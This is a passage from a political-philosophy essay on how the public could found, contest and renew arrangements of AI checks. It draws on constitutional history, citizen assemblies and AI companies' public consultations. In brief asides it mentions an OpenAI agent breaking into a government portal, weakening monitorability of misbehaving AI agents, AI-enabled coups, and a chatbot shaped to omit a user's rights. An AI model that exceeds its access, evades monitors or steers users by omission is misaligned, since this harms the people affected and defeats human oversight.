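Pettit borrows another example from Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer. La Boétie argued that a despot's subjects keep him in power by paying his taxes and obeying his laws, so they could bring him down simply by stopping. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy. The subjects routinely obey, each expecting the others to do the same, but they have no plan for stopping together and cannot do so without one.

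Pettit does not discuss AI checks, but it can be inferred from his theory that citizens, however numerous, do not control an arrangement of AI checks unless they have a known procedure for challenging it. This follows if citizens control only what they have a ready plan for controlling. The same reasoning is used to argue that the people do not dominate individuals, but here it shows a limit on what the people can do.

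Suppose the closed agency pays 100,000 households, all of which would oppose the two-objection rule if asked. They would still have no more joint control over the rule than the jogger's neighbours have over her. They meet the first of Lovett and Pettit's conditions, a shared wish. They fail the second because the director does not publish the memos, so most households have never heard of the rule and cannot know that others oppose it. They also fail the third, because there is no office, deadline or form of complaint that each could expect the others to use.

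The lifeguard example suggests that claimants also need to know when the checks change. A team that follows plans acts when it recognises the situation a plan is for, so lifeguards who cannot see the water cannot use their plan for rescuing swimmers. Similarly, if the law gave claimants a right to challenge any change to the checks but let the director make changes in secret, claimants would never know when to use that right.

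Pettit could object that people in a democracy already have general plans that cover AI checks, since they can vote, sue, write to newspapers and march about them. These methods give people some control, particularly over a legislature that could pass a statute to bind the director. But the settings of AI checks seldom decide elections, and there is no set process for changing them in response to a march. The general plans are also weaker against a private company, whose managers do not stand for election. The inference therefore supports a claim about how much control people have. Without a procedure of their own for challenging the checks, they may have some control over whoever governs the configurer and almost none over what the configurer does.

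This also means a configurer can take away popular control without threatening anyone. In the earlier example, the director could change the tribunal's deadlines and fees by memo. Claimants could remain as numerous and as angry as before, and free to say so, but the director would have removed the one thing each of them could count on the others to do.

A formal procedure is not enough, though. Ingham and Lovett argue that popular control needs a political culture as well as institutions, because people must trust that enough others will join in and must feel some duty to do their part. If claimants feared that they would lose their benefits if they brought a challenge, or assumed that nobody else would bother, they would still be unable to use the procedure together.

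People sometimes go beyond their existing procedures. Pettit's example is the adoption of the US Constitution in 1787, when Americans used democratic methods to make a change that no existing rule provided for. He treats this as a power that a people might come to have, not one they already hold. By the same standard, the chance of claimants one day forcing the director to back down through mass protest does not mean that they control the director now.

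## Popular authority over the founding design

If citizens need a known procedure to control an arrangement of AI checks, somebody has to write it. If the benefits agency's director writes it, the director still dominates the claimants. The alternative is for the people subject to the checks to choose the first arrangement themselves, including the rules for changing it.

### Who writes the first rules

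Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a French clergyman, gave the classic account of such a choice in *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet of January 1789. Louis XVI had summoned the Estates-General, in which the clergy, the nobility and everyone else traditionally had one vote each, so the first two could outvote more than nine-tenths of the population. The French were arguing over whether to keep that rule. Sieyès answered that no existing body could settle the matter. Legislatures and courts are constituted powers, which get their authority from a constitution and so cannot remake it. He held that only the nation has the constituent power to do that. Since a whole nation cannot meet, he argued, it should appoint special representatives for this one task, and no earlier rule could bind how it appointed them.

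By this reasoning, the director's memos are an abuse even when they are sensible, because an official who holds power under the arrangement is rewriting it.

In *On Revolution* (1963), Hannah Arendt criticised Sieyès for putting the nation's will above all law. He did this to solve the problem that people who meet to write a constitution have no constitutional authority to do it, since the document that might authorise them does not exist yet. She thought a will makes a poor foundation because it can change overnight and anyone who claims to speak for it can overturn the last settlement. France adopted four constitutions in the ten years after 1789. Arendt preferred the American founding, which drew on townships and states that already governed themselves.

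Someone has to design the procedure that authorises a constitution, and that design needs authorising too. This circle is known as the founding paradox. Before a people can vote, somebody has to decide who belongs to it, what the question is and how many votes are enough. A preliminary vote on those matters would raise the same questions again. This resembles the regress of guardians, except that it runs backwards in time.

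Founders may also fear what the people would choose. According to Liberty Matters' *Whose Tyranny?*, the English republicans of the 1650s, who had abolished the monarchy in the people's name, knew that any free election would return a parliament ready to restore it. The poet John Milton was eventually prepared to defend the republic with a permanent senate and no lower house.

The American founders took more of a risk with the voters, though they broke the existing rules to do it. Under the Articles of Confederation, an amendment needed the approval of Congress and of all thirteen state legislatures. Twelve states sent delegates to Philadelphia in 1787, and Congress had asked them only to revise the Articles. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and their own rule for approving it, under which it would take effect once special conventions in nine states had ratified it. Voters elected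 nearly all the delegates to those conventions, but most of the voters were white men with property. Enslaved people, almost a fifth of the population, had no say.

Pettit calls a change of this kind extra-constitutional. He concedes that a people might use the same power to persecute a minority, for instance by no longer protecting it against the state, and thinks we should worry about this in proportion to its likelihood. That is a fair answer to the charge that the people already dominate the minority, but it offers little reassurance to a group with reason to think persecution likely.

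The paradox is less severe for a system of AI checks within one country than it was in 1787, because an elected legislature and working courts already exist. The legislature can set up a founding process by statute, and though it may be flawed in this role, voters can remove its members.

### British Columbia and Iceland

Two governments have let ordinary citizens redesign the rules under which politicians hold power. In 2003, the legislature of British Columbia, a Canadian province, agreed to create a citizens' assembly on how the province elects its legislators. Politicians who have won under one voting rule have a reason to keep it, so they were in roughly the same position as the director. Officials wrote to people picked at random from the voters' list, then drew lots among those willing to serve, taking one man and one woman from each of the 79 districts. The draw produced no Indigenous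 members, so the organisers added two, bringing the assembly to 160 members and a chair.

The members spent much of 2004 studying electoral systems with political scientists and held fifty public hearings. They voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the change, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. The change failed because the legislature had required 60% of the vote across the province as well as majorities in 60% of the districts. In a second referendum, in 2009, support fell to 39%.

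Iceland went further after its banks collapsed in 2008. In November 2010, about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, met for a day to discuss what a new constitution should contain. Voters then elected 25 people from 522 candidates to draft it. The Supreme Court annulled the election over technical faults, and parliament appointed almost the same people as a constitutional council. The council posted its drafts online as it worked, took public comments, and unanimously approved a full text in July 2011.

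Parliament put six questions to an advisory referendum in October 2012. About half the electorate took part, and two-thirds of voters wanted the council's text to be the basis of a new constitution. Parliament ended its session the next spring without a final vote, opponents of the draft won the election that followed, and later parliaments did not adopt it. The politicians had some grounds for caution, since only about a third of the electorate had voted yes. But they could block the draft by letting time run out, without openly rejecting it, whereas British Columbia's proposal at least failed under a rule everyone knew beforehand.

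### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, in the best-known attempt to involve the public in an AI system's founding rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

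The organisers made many decisions before and after the voting. A survey company recruited a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. The organisers screened out people who had not recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had submitted confused statements. They also supplied 21 examples of suitable contributions, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. All 21 began with "The AI should" or "The AI shouldn't". That wording suits rules about how a chatbot talks, but does little to encourage proposals about who should check the chatbot or who should be able to change the rules.

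Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 blog post about the project, explains that the nonprofit alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had chosen with Anthropic, and that 275 remained. The nonprofit removed "The AI should report illegal activity" for the practical reason that new principles cannot give a model the means to report anything. But the statement also concerned the arrangement of checks, specifically what should happen when an AI system discovers wrongdoing.

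Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second, and kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own principles. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement could pass if 95% of one group and 77% of the other agreed with it (0.95 × 0.77 = 0.73), but not with 95% and 60% (0.57).

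*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, because either group could keep a statement out, but it does not protect a minority too small or too scattered to form a group. If benefit claimants made up a tenth of each group and all of them rejected a rule that everyone else liked, the rule would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and pass easily.

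The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their principles. The model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. The instructions had told participants they would play a part in decision-making at a leading AI lab, but Anthropic was under no obligation to use the result. When it published the findings, its commercial model, Claude, used principles that employees had selected. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their work did not address public input into organisational or governance decisions, and might distract people from it.

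In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists "several Claude models" among its authors and thanks external reviewers. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that the new document does not mention the 2023 experiment, in which the public's principles overlapped with the company's by about 50%. Abiri recasts this as a 50% divergence, which makes the disagreement sound larger than it was, because an idea that appears in only one list need not conflict with anything in the other. He is more convincing in his main argument, that publishing a constitution tells people what its authors intend but does not make the authors accountable to them.

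Anthropic also did not say who is in charge of changes to the constitution or who has to approve them, as thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. He wants the company to promise to consult the lead author, Amanda Askell, and the latest Claude Opus model, and to disclose any decision to overrule either of them. These promises would restrain the company a little but would not give the public a vote.

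Companies have continued to consult people, sometimes on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Most respondents agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. For Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries told the company what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time away from work. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports talks with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about what good character would mean for a model. The company hoped these talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, and left the topic of how power is distributed for later conversations.

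OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within whatever is left. The new version has guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and OpenAI invited the public to comment on its values and trade-offs. But requiring a model to cooperate with its overseers still leaves OpenAI to decide who they are.

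| | British Columbia | Iceland | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | The legislature | Parliament set the council's task and wrote the referendum questions | The organisers |
| Who chose the participants | Officials, by lot among willing voters | Organisers, by lot, for the forum; voters, then parliament, for the council | A survey company, under the organisers' criteria |
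| Who chose the experts | The assembly's staff | A committee appointed by parliament prepared the material; the council took further advice | No expert teaching; the researchers turned statements into principles |
| Who could set the result aside | The legislature, through the threshold it had fixed beforehand | Parliament, by not voting | Anthropic |
| What participants considered | How votes become seats | The whole constitution | How a chatbot should behave |

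The last row matters most for AI checks. British Columbians and Icelanders considered how public power should be organised, while none of the AI consultations asked participants which systems should check which others, what information the checking systems should have, or what they should have the power to stop. Participants could probably understand these questions, since the British Columbians mastered ways of counting votes at least as intricate as the difference between requiring one objection and requiring two.

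### Can later acceptance cure a bad start?

Hardly anyone now thinks the US Constitution is illegitimate because the delegates of 1787 exceeded their instructions. One could similarly argue that an arrangement of AI checks doesn't need to be founded democratically, so long as people come to accept it.

Whether people have accepted an arrangement depends on what else they could have done. Pettit allows that citizens can uphold a limit on the state by not taking the available steps to lift it, which presupposes that such steps exist. The agency's claimants keep applying for benefits under the director's arrangement because they need the money, and their silence is no more a sign of consent than a slave's is.

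Asking the claimants to vote might not help much either. Suppose the director asks them to approve the present arrangement, with its two-objection rule, and says the agency will run without any checkers if they refuse. On the earlier figures for independent checkers, 104 of every 1,000 households facing a wrongful stop would lose their money under the arrangement, and all 1,000 would lose it without checkers. Nearly every claimant would vote yes, but the vote would show only that they prefer this arrangement to having no checkers. The director left a one-objection rule off the ballot, and under that rule only 8 of every 1,000 households would lose their money.

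Public acceptance can make up for a flawed founding only if refusing a design leads to a new draft instead of leaving people without protection. People must also be able to refuse more than once, which depends on how the arrangement can be amended and renewed.

### Drawing lots

Sortition, or choosing people at random, prevents an organiser from selecting allies. If the legislature drew 100 adults by lot to design the agency's checks, neither the director nor the vendors would know beforehand whom to win over, and the members would not face re-election.

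But a fair draw would select few claimants, because they are a small minority of the population. If 3% of adults receive benefits from the agency, a panel of 100 will have three claimants on average, and about one panel in twenty will have none (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). British Columbia's organisers dealt with a similar gap by adding members. There is a good case for reserving perhaps half the agency panel's seats for claimants, because wrongful stops harm them, while other taxpayers bear the cost of delay. Whoever sets that share will make a large part of the decision, so the legislature should set it openly. A screening test like the one in the 2023 experiment would also do more damage here, since it might exclude the claimants who know least about AI and would find it hardest to fight a mistaken decision.

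Choosing a panel at random also doesn't give it control of the agenda. The director could ask the panel how strictly to define hardship and never mention the power to change everything by memo. James Harrington, another English republican of the 1650s, designed a legislature with this weakness. As Liberty Matters explains, a select senate would debate and make proposals, and a larger, less aristocratic house would vote on them in silence.

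In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a modern council that would also select from drafts without writing them. Its members, 100 randomly chosen Americans, would serve for two years after three months of training and pick three constitutions for AI models. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would probably be central to preparing the council's training material, and would also analyse the drafts. Frazier insists that the Center would not choose among them, but people new to a subject are likely to depend a good deal on whoever teaches them.

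### Rival drafts

Frazier's council has an advantage over Harrington's silent house because its drafts would come from several sources. AI companies, nonprofits and universities could submit drafts, and so could any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. A group that found every draft unacceptable could, in principle, write its own. But the signature requirement is too high for the people who might most need to do so. The agency pays 100,000 households, so the claimants could submit their own draft only if someone in every household signed it or other people helped.

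The developers would keep a good deal of freedom under this plan. They could choose the least demanding of the three constitutions, or ignore all three by giving up federal contracts, though Frazier expects few to give up such profitable work. Like the earlier consultations, his council would choose how models behave rather than who checks them.

The method would suit an arrangement of checks better than it suits a code of conduct, because drafters who must all complete the same table cannot easily hide what they have left out. Suppose the legislature pays the claimants' organisations, the caseworkers' union and the agency itself to each draft a design for the agency. Each has to fill in every line, from what the law checker may read to who may amend the arrangement. The agency's draft lets the director amend it, while the claimants' draft requires a tribunal's consent. A panel with seats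 reserved for claimants then picks a draft or sends all three back. If the panel had seen only the agency's draft, it might never have noticed that there was a choice about who may amend the arrangement.

This works only if the drafters are independent of one another. Three bodies that hired the same consultant, or asked the same AI model for a first draft, might all leave out the same thing. The legislature would also have to set in advance what happens once the panel has chosen. For example, a statute could put the winning draft into force after ninety days unless the legislature voted it down in public. Politicians could still reject the draft, but they could not shelve it without a vote, as Iceland's parliament did.

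The legislature would still shape the founding design by deciding how many bodies may draft, how much each may spend and how the panel votes. The order of the votes could also affect the result if majorities of the panel preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But the legislature would have much less control over the content than the director has now, and claimants who lost would have better reason to attribute the result to tough luck.

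It is much harder to see who could take the legislature's role for a company whose models people use worldwide. Abiri uses the term "political community deficit" to mean that no democratic body has the authority to decide the principles that govern AI. The 2023 experiment sampled only Americans, and Frazier's council would consist only of Americans, even though an OpenAI agent has already broken into an Australian government portal. Each country could hold its own founding process and make compliance a condition of selling there. The European Union might have a large enough market to insist on this. But the company might stop selling to a small country that tried, and people there would still be exposed to whatever the company's agents did on the internet.

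## Keeping the arrangement open to challenge

Choosing the checks fairly achieves little if one official can change them afterwards. Suppose a panel with seats reserved for claimants chooses the benefits agency's checks, and the director then resumes changing them by memo. Within a few years the director would control the arrangement again. To keep control of it, claimants must be able to keep challenging the arrangement itself, which is different from appealing against one stopped payment.

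Most writing about challenges to algorithms is about appeals. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contestability from recourse. People seeking recourse accept a decision as correct and try to get a different one next time, while people contesting it think it is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates contesting a past decision from asking whether anyone should use the system on a whole population, and argues that the two may require very different information. It adds that mistakes sometimes come from outside the model's logic.

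The claimant whose file contained a stranger's wages can contest the decision by proving that the wages aren't hers, but this leaves in place the rule that routed a correct objection to a log. *The Digital Gorilla* similarly criticizes data protection law for treating harms as violations of individual rights, which leaves little room to contest the wider effects of AI systems.

### One challenge from start to finish

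Suppose a statute lets claimants challenge the arrangement. The agency must publish the table of settings and announce each change thirty days ahead, including changes made by a vendor's software update. A claimant whose payment was stopped therefore learns that one checker objected and that the rule requires two objections to prevent a stop. She corrects her file and gets her money back, and a claimants' association challenges the rule.

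The association starts with the log. Using the earlier figures for independent checkers, 104 of every 1,000 wrongful stops get through, and 96 of those draw exactly one objection. But so do 243 of every 1,000 justified stops. If the system proposes as many wrongful stops as justified ones, the director can truthfully answer that 72% of lone objections are mistaken (243 out of 339).

To find the other 28%, the association hires a checker from a company that has no contract with the agency and gives it the complete files for a random sample of stops, which must include stops that drew no objection. If the agency's checkers share errors as much as in the simple model with a 0.56 correlation, 158 of every 1,000 wrongful stops get through, and 116 of those leave no trace in the log.

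The association then reruns the sample under other rules. If the checkers are independent, a one-objection rule would protect 96 more households per 1,000 wrongful stops than the two-objection rule, but delay 243 more of every 1,000 justified stops. A compromise would let the facts checker hold up a stop alone, while the other two would have to agree. It would miss 72 of every 1,000 wrongful stops, compared with 104 under the two-objection rule, and delay 109 of every 1,000 justified ones, compared with 28. The tribunal, whose members the director does not appoint, suspends the two-objection rule while it considers these figures, and can order a change. Whether or not it does, the arrangement comes up for renewal after a fixed number of years.

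| If this is missing | How the challenge ends |
|---|---|
| Public notice | The claimant learns only that payroll records show wages in her name. She corrects them and never hears of the rule. |
| Standing | The tribunal dismisses the case once she has her money, because the association has no right to bring it. |
| Access to evidence | The director quotes the 72%, and nobody can say which lone objections were right. |
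| A checker the director did not choose | One of the agency's vendors examines the sample and misses what its own checker missed before. |
| An independent forum | The director appoints the tribunal's members for a year at a time, and they hope for another year. |
| A remedy against the arrangement | The claimant receives compensation, and the rule stays. |
| Periodic renewal | The association loses, and nobody has to look at the rule again, even after the vendors replace every model. |

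Notice to claimants has to include the reasons for a rule. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes contestability as a way for people to demand justifications as well as factual explanations, and argues that information should connect to some means of control. A published table would show claimants that the rule requires two objections, but not why they should bear the losses from errors instead of the agency paying for them.

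Access to evidence must also let claimants investigate their own questions. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that scholars have confused explaining a decision with enabling people to challenge it. When an organisation explains itself, it selects what to disclose. The paper proposes letting affected people change the inputs to a decision, see whether the outcome changes, and use the results in an appeal, without learning how the model works. The association's rerun applies the same idea to the settings. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes guaranteeing reviewers access to material about the whole system when individual decisions depend on it, and setting time limits for their answers.

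Supporters of a proposal to open Oklahoma's primary elections submitted more than 209,000 signatures, but in March 2026 the secretary of state accepted only 142,567. KGOU's *Oklahoma high court questions why Secretary of State hasn’t shown its work* (2026) reports that the office had used some older AI technology, under human oversight, and could not match 57,841 signature lines to voters with 80% confidence. The office had not told the supporters which signatures it rejected or why, so they could not contest individual rejections. Its lawyer told the state's Supreme Court that it would provide a report if the justices ordered one. Citizens had to sue to find out what an AI system had done when it helped decide whether they could use a formal channel of challenge.

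Hiring a checker costs money that people on benefits don't have. The legislature could require the agency to pay a fixed share of its checking budget into a fund that claimants' organisations control. The power to suspend a rule also matters, because claimants lose much more from delay than the agency does. If the system proposes 200 wrongful stops a month and the case lasts six months, about 115 more households would wrongly lose their payments with the two-objection rule in force during the hearing than with a one-objection rule.

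### Asking voters whether to start again

American states have long experience of periodic renewal, and fourteen of their constitutions require a regular vote on whether to call a convention to revise the whole document. According to Ballotpedia's *Fourteen states require periodic votes on a constitutional convention question*, Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island must hold the vote every ten years, Michigan every sixteen, and eight others, including New York and Ohio, every twenty. *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America's Founding* (2025) explains that the people vote on whether to hold a convention, on the delegates, and on what the delegates propose. The automatic question is meant to bypass legislators, who might prefer not to ask it.

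Voters nearly always reject calls for a constitutional convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 19 votes between 1965 and 1984, seven of which led to a convention, and 36 votes between 1986 and 2022, none of which did. The last successful call was in Rhode Island in 1984. Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral* records that the resulting convention put 14 amendments to voters two years later.

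Michigan asked its voters again on 3 November 2026 whether to hold a constitutional convention. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that the Associated Press called the result that night, when 16% of the votes had been counted and 75.6% of those were against a convention. Michigan voters had also refused in 1978, 1994 and 2010.

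These refusals don't show that the device is useless. A Michigan voter who votes no has declined an available step, and Pettit counts people as upholding a limit only if they have done that. The closed agency's claimants have never had that chance. But the question is crude, because voters must either open the entire constitution to revision or leave it alone. They may also face it without much debate. Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* quotes John Dinan, who writes on state constitutions and argues that voters are much more likely to hear substantial discussion when a legislature has chosen to propose a convention. A renewal vote on AI checks would probably work better if it offered rival drafts.

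Whoever interprets the counting rule can also defeat a majority. Proposals for a constitutional convention won 50.6% of the vote in Hawaii in 1996 and 54.4% in Maryland in 2010, but neither convention took place. Legislators argued that approval required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so people who skipped the question in effect voted no. Michigan had the same obstacle until a voter initiative removed it in 1960, according to CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means*. Voters approved a convention the following year, and it wrote the state's present constitution.

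Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least every twenty years on whether to call a constitutional convention, but it makes no official responsible for holding it, and voters last had one in 1970. In 1994 they refused, by 52% to 48%, to repeal the requirement, and the legislature still did not schedule a vote. KGOU's *Stitt calls on Oklahoma voters to decide* (2026) reports that the House speaker admits the state is out of compliance. The Senate rejected the House's latest bill because it would have given the House more than twice as many delegates as the Senate.

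In August 2026 Governor Kevin Stitt ordered, on his own authority, an April 2027 vote on a constitutional convention. The attorney general denies that Stitt has that authority, and a former legislator, Mark McBride, has sued to stop the vote. McBride relies on a precedent that lets resident taxpayers challenge some laws involving public spending, according to KGOU's *Former state lawmaker sues Stitt over call for Oklahoma constitutional convention* (2026). Similarly broad standing would let almost anyone challenge the agency's checks.

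Even a yes vote may not be enough. Iowans voted for a constitutional convention in 1922, but their legislature refused to pass the law needed to hold it, according to concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*. Missing a renewal date should therefore have a consequence that does not depend on the configurer. For example, if the agency missed the deadline for its renewal vote, every change the director had made since the last vote could lapse.

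### The rule that has to stay closed

Claimants gain little from a right to reopen the arrangement if the director can repeal that right. The founders have to entrench it by making it harder to change than the other rules, or impossible to change. Keeping the arrangement open to challenge therefore requires restricting changes to at least one of its rules. In Oklahoma in 1994, a swing of just over two percentage points would have let that year's majority end the right of all later majorities to vote on a constitutional convention.

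Entrenching a rule of this kind binds people later, which may look undemocratic, but it takes away only their power to shut others out. Later claimants and voters could still change how many objections are needed, what each checker reads and who supplies the checkers.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, closes much more to change. Two-thirds of each chamber of parliament can amend most of it, but Article 79(3), the "eternity clause", forbids any majority from making amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. The drafters remembered 1933, when parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The clause protects the substance of the constitution, whereas an entrenched right to reopen AI checks would protect only a procedure, and whoever used it would decide what the checks should be.

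Someone still has to interpret Germany's eternity clause. In 1968 parliament amended the Basic Law to let the state tap telephones in some cases without telling the people concerned, with review by parliament's appointees instead of the courts. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970, though three judges thought it violated the clause. Under Article 146, the Basic Law itself ceases to apply once the German people freely adopt another constitution. The agency's arrangement could similarly allow for its own replacement through a new founding process, as long as the director could not start or control that process by memo.

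Deciding how much of an arrangement to close to challenge is harder. In 2025, Oklahoma's legislature kept the right to petition for new laws but limited how many signatures could come from each county. Tulsa and Oklahoma counties, home to nearly 37% of the state's residents, could supply only 20% of the signatures. KGOU's *Oklahoma Supreme Court strikes down restrictions on citizen initiative petitions* (2026) reports that the court overturned the law in November by one vote, five to four.

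Entrenching the right to challenge the agency's checks would therefore not be enough if the director could still raise the fee or shorten the deadline. But fixing every fee and deadline permanently would also prevent improvements. A one-way rule might solve this. Changes that made a challenge easier would take effect at once, while changes that made it harder would need the tribunal's consent and approval at the next renewal vote. The tribunal would have to decide whether a change made challenges easier or harder, so its independence would need the same protection.

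### Secrecy, capture, instability and speed

Publishing an arrangement of checks could help people defeat it. A fraudster who knew which payroll patterns alert the facts checker could avoid them. That is a good reason to keep the patterns secret, but not to hide the director's power to change the rules by memo, since knowing about it would give a fraudster almost nothing. The tests proposed in *Beyond Explanation* keep a model's workings private, though anyone allowed unlimited tests could find the patterns by trial and error. The tribunal could limit the number of tests or run them itself.

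Some arrangements, such as those that test for dangerous capabilities, may need more secrecy than that. A security-cleared advocate could then argue the public's case in a closed hearing, and the secrecy could expire on a fixed date. The public would have to trust the advocate, so it would have less control than in an open hearing.

Organised interests could also take over the process. Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down* reports that when New Yorkers voted in 2017 on whether to hold a constitutional convention, unions, environmental groups and officials from both main parties warned that rich special interests could use it to undermine existing rights. About 83% of voters rejected the convention. In the agency's case, a vendor might fund a challenge to a rival's checker or help elect renewal delegates who want laxer checks.

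But a vendor that wants to influence the closed agency has to win over only one person. The legislature could also bar companies with agency contracts from funding challenges. On the day Michigan's voters rejected a convention, they approved a comparable rule restricting political contributions from regulated utilities and large government contractors. Organisation can be a danger, but scattered claimants need somebody to bring them together. *Political Parties and Republican Democracy* argues that parties are essential to elections and, for a similar reason, to contestation.

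*Two statewide proposals head to Michigan's November ballot* (The Arab American News, 2026) reports that opponents of Michigan's convention also cited its cost and the uncertainty of opening the constitution to broad revision. Constant challenges could also leave the agency's staff unsure which rules applied. This fear is probably exaggerated for renewal votes, since 36 in a row in the states produced no convention. For challenges between votes, the tribunal could refuse to hear the same complaint twice without new evidence.

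But the states' intervals are too long for AI. When Michigan voted in 2010, nobody was using language models to check anything. A sensible rule might require renewal every two or three years, or sooner if the agency replaced most of the models.

Speed is a more serious problem. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher who has written about AI-enabled coups, said that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds and may not carry over to AI. OpenAI's system for halting research jobs works in 35 seconds, so no tribunal could review a decision to halt one before it took effect.

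A tribunal can review the rules behind fast decisions if those rules change slowly. The agency could check thousands of files a night under settings that nobody may alter without thirty days' notice. If a checker broke down or an attacker got into it, the director could change the settings at once, but the change would lapse after two weeks unless the tribunal confirmed it. This would not work if AI systems had to rewrite the checks every night to keep up with an opponent. It also helps less when the harm is permanent, because the tribunal can restore a payment but cannot undo the theft of a million medical records. In such cases, people need to contest the arrangement before it takes effect.

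### Whether people can judge the checks

The hardest objection to answer is that all of this assumes people can tell a good arrangement from a bad one. If AI systems become far more capable than the people who live under their decisions, those people may lose that ability. Claimants could then have every element of contestability on paper but be unable to use any of them.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed, without saying so, that those who govern and those they govern think in roughly comparable ways. A theory that requires citizens to accept the reasons for a law assumes they can follow those reasons, and Pettit's requirement that they contest arbitrary interference assumes they can recognise it. Rost thinks nobody examined the assumption because it had always held.

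To test it, Rost sets six requirements for any institution: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction or shutdown, non-domination, limited scope, and the ability to survive failures. Existing institutions can be weak on one requirement and strong on another. A central bank may be vague about its reasoning, but legislators can question its leaders, see whether inflation is on target, and eventually appoint somebody else.

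Rost then applies the requirements to an imaginary superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role. The system tries to do its job, and human institutions may override it and must periodically reauthorise it. Even so, legislators could not follow its reasons, judge its answers to their questions or be sure that a sanction would work. Safeguards that used to make up for one another's weaknesses would fail together, because they all depend on humans being able to evaluate what the system does.

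The effect is the same as when AI checkers share errors. If the tribunal, the legislature and the press each missed one in three harmful changes independently, one in 27 would get past all three. If they all missed the same changes, one in three would get past them.

Rost finds that the imaginary system fails four of the six requirements in ways that better technology would not fix. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, by confining the system to a narrow task and by not relying on a single machine. The other two, which concern public justification and domination, would need new theory. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming the institution, but reform may not help when the power comes from the difference in ability itself.

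One could object that the result was inevitable, since a theory that requires people to understand their rulers will condemn any ruler they cannot understand. Rost answers that the six requirements do not condemn everything, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the requirements can distinguish between institutions, but not that public understanding is indispensable. Someone who cares only about outcomes would deny that it is.

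Rost's imaginary case also involves a single AI system. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need several systems checking one another, but leaves that case for separate treatment. Rival checkers would help if one system broke down or turned hostile. They would not by themselves restore people's ability to evaluate, because someone would still have to judge whether the checkers were doing their job and whether the configurer had given them the right job.

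Rost distinguishes between reasoning that people cannot see and reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it, and how soon the problem will arise depends on this distinction. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges continue to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its workings were hidden only because its developer claimed them as a trade secret. Most of today's obstacles to contesting AI checks, such as unpublished settings, redacted reports and a classified testing process, are also forms of secrecy that laws can remove.

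Reasoning that people cannot follow is a harder problem, and oversight already seems to be getting more difficult. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

An arrangement of checks can be much simpler than the systems in it. Anyone can read the seven lines of the agency's table, but its effects are harder to see. Few readers would guess that a summary containing only true statements could double the number of stops a careful checker approves. An AI system told to improve the checks could also replace the seven lines with ten thousand conditional rules that protected claimants better but that no person could understand.

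### Who configures the advisers

People who cannot judge the checks themselves could ask an AI system to do it. In Qureshi's interview, Hadshar predicts that events will move so fast that people will have to use AI to filter information for what deserves their attention, and warns that the filters may be biased. She would make sure that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists have access to the most capable systems, so that the executive is not the only one with access.

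But someone configures the adviser too. Suppose the claimant asks a chatbot what to do about her stopped payment. It gives her correct and sympathetic advice on removing the stranger's wages from her file, but doesn't mention her right to challenge the two-objection rule. She gets her money back and is grateful. If the chatbot's maker also supplies the agency's checkers, the company has a reason to train it to answer this way. A default that nobody thought about would have the same effect.

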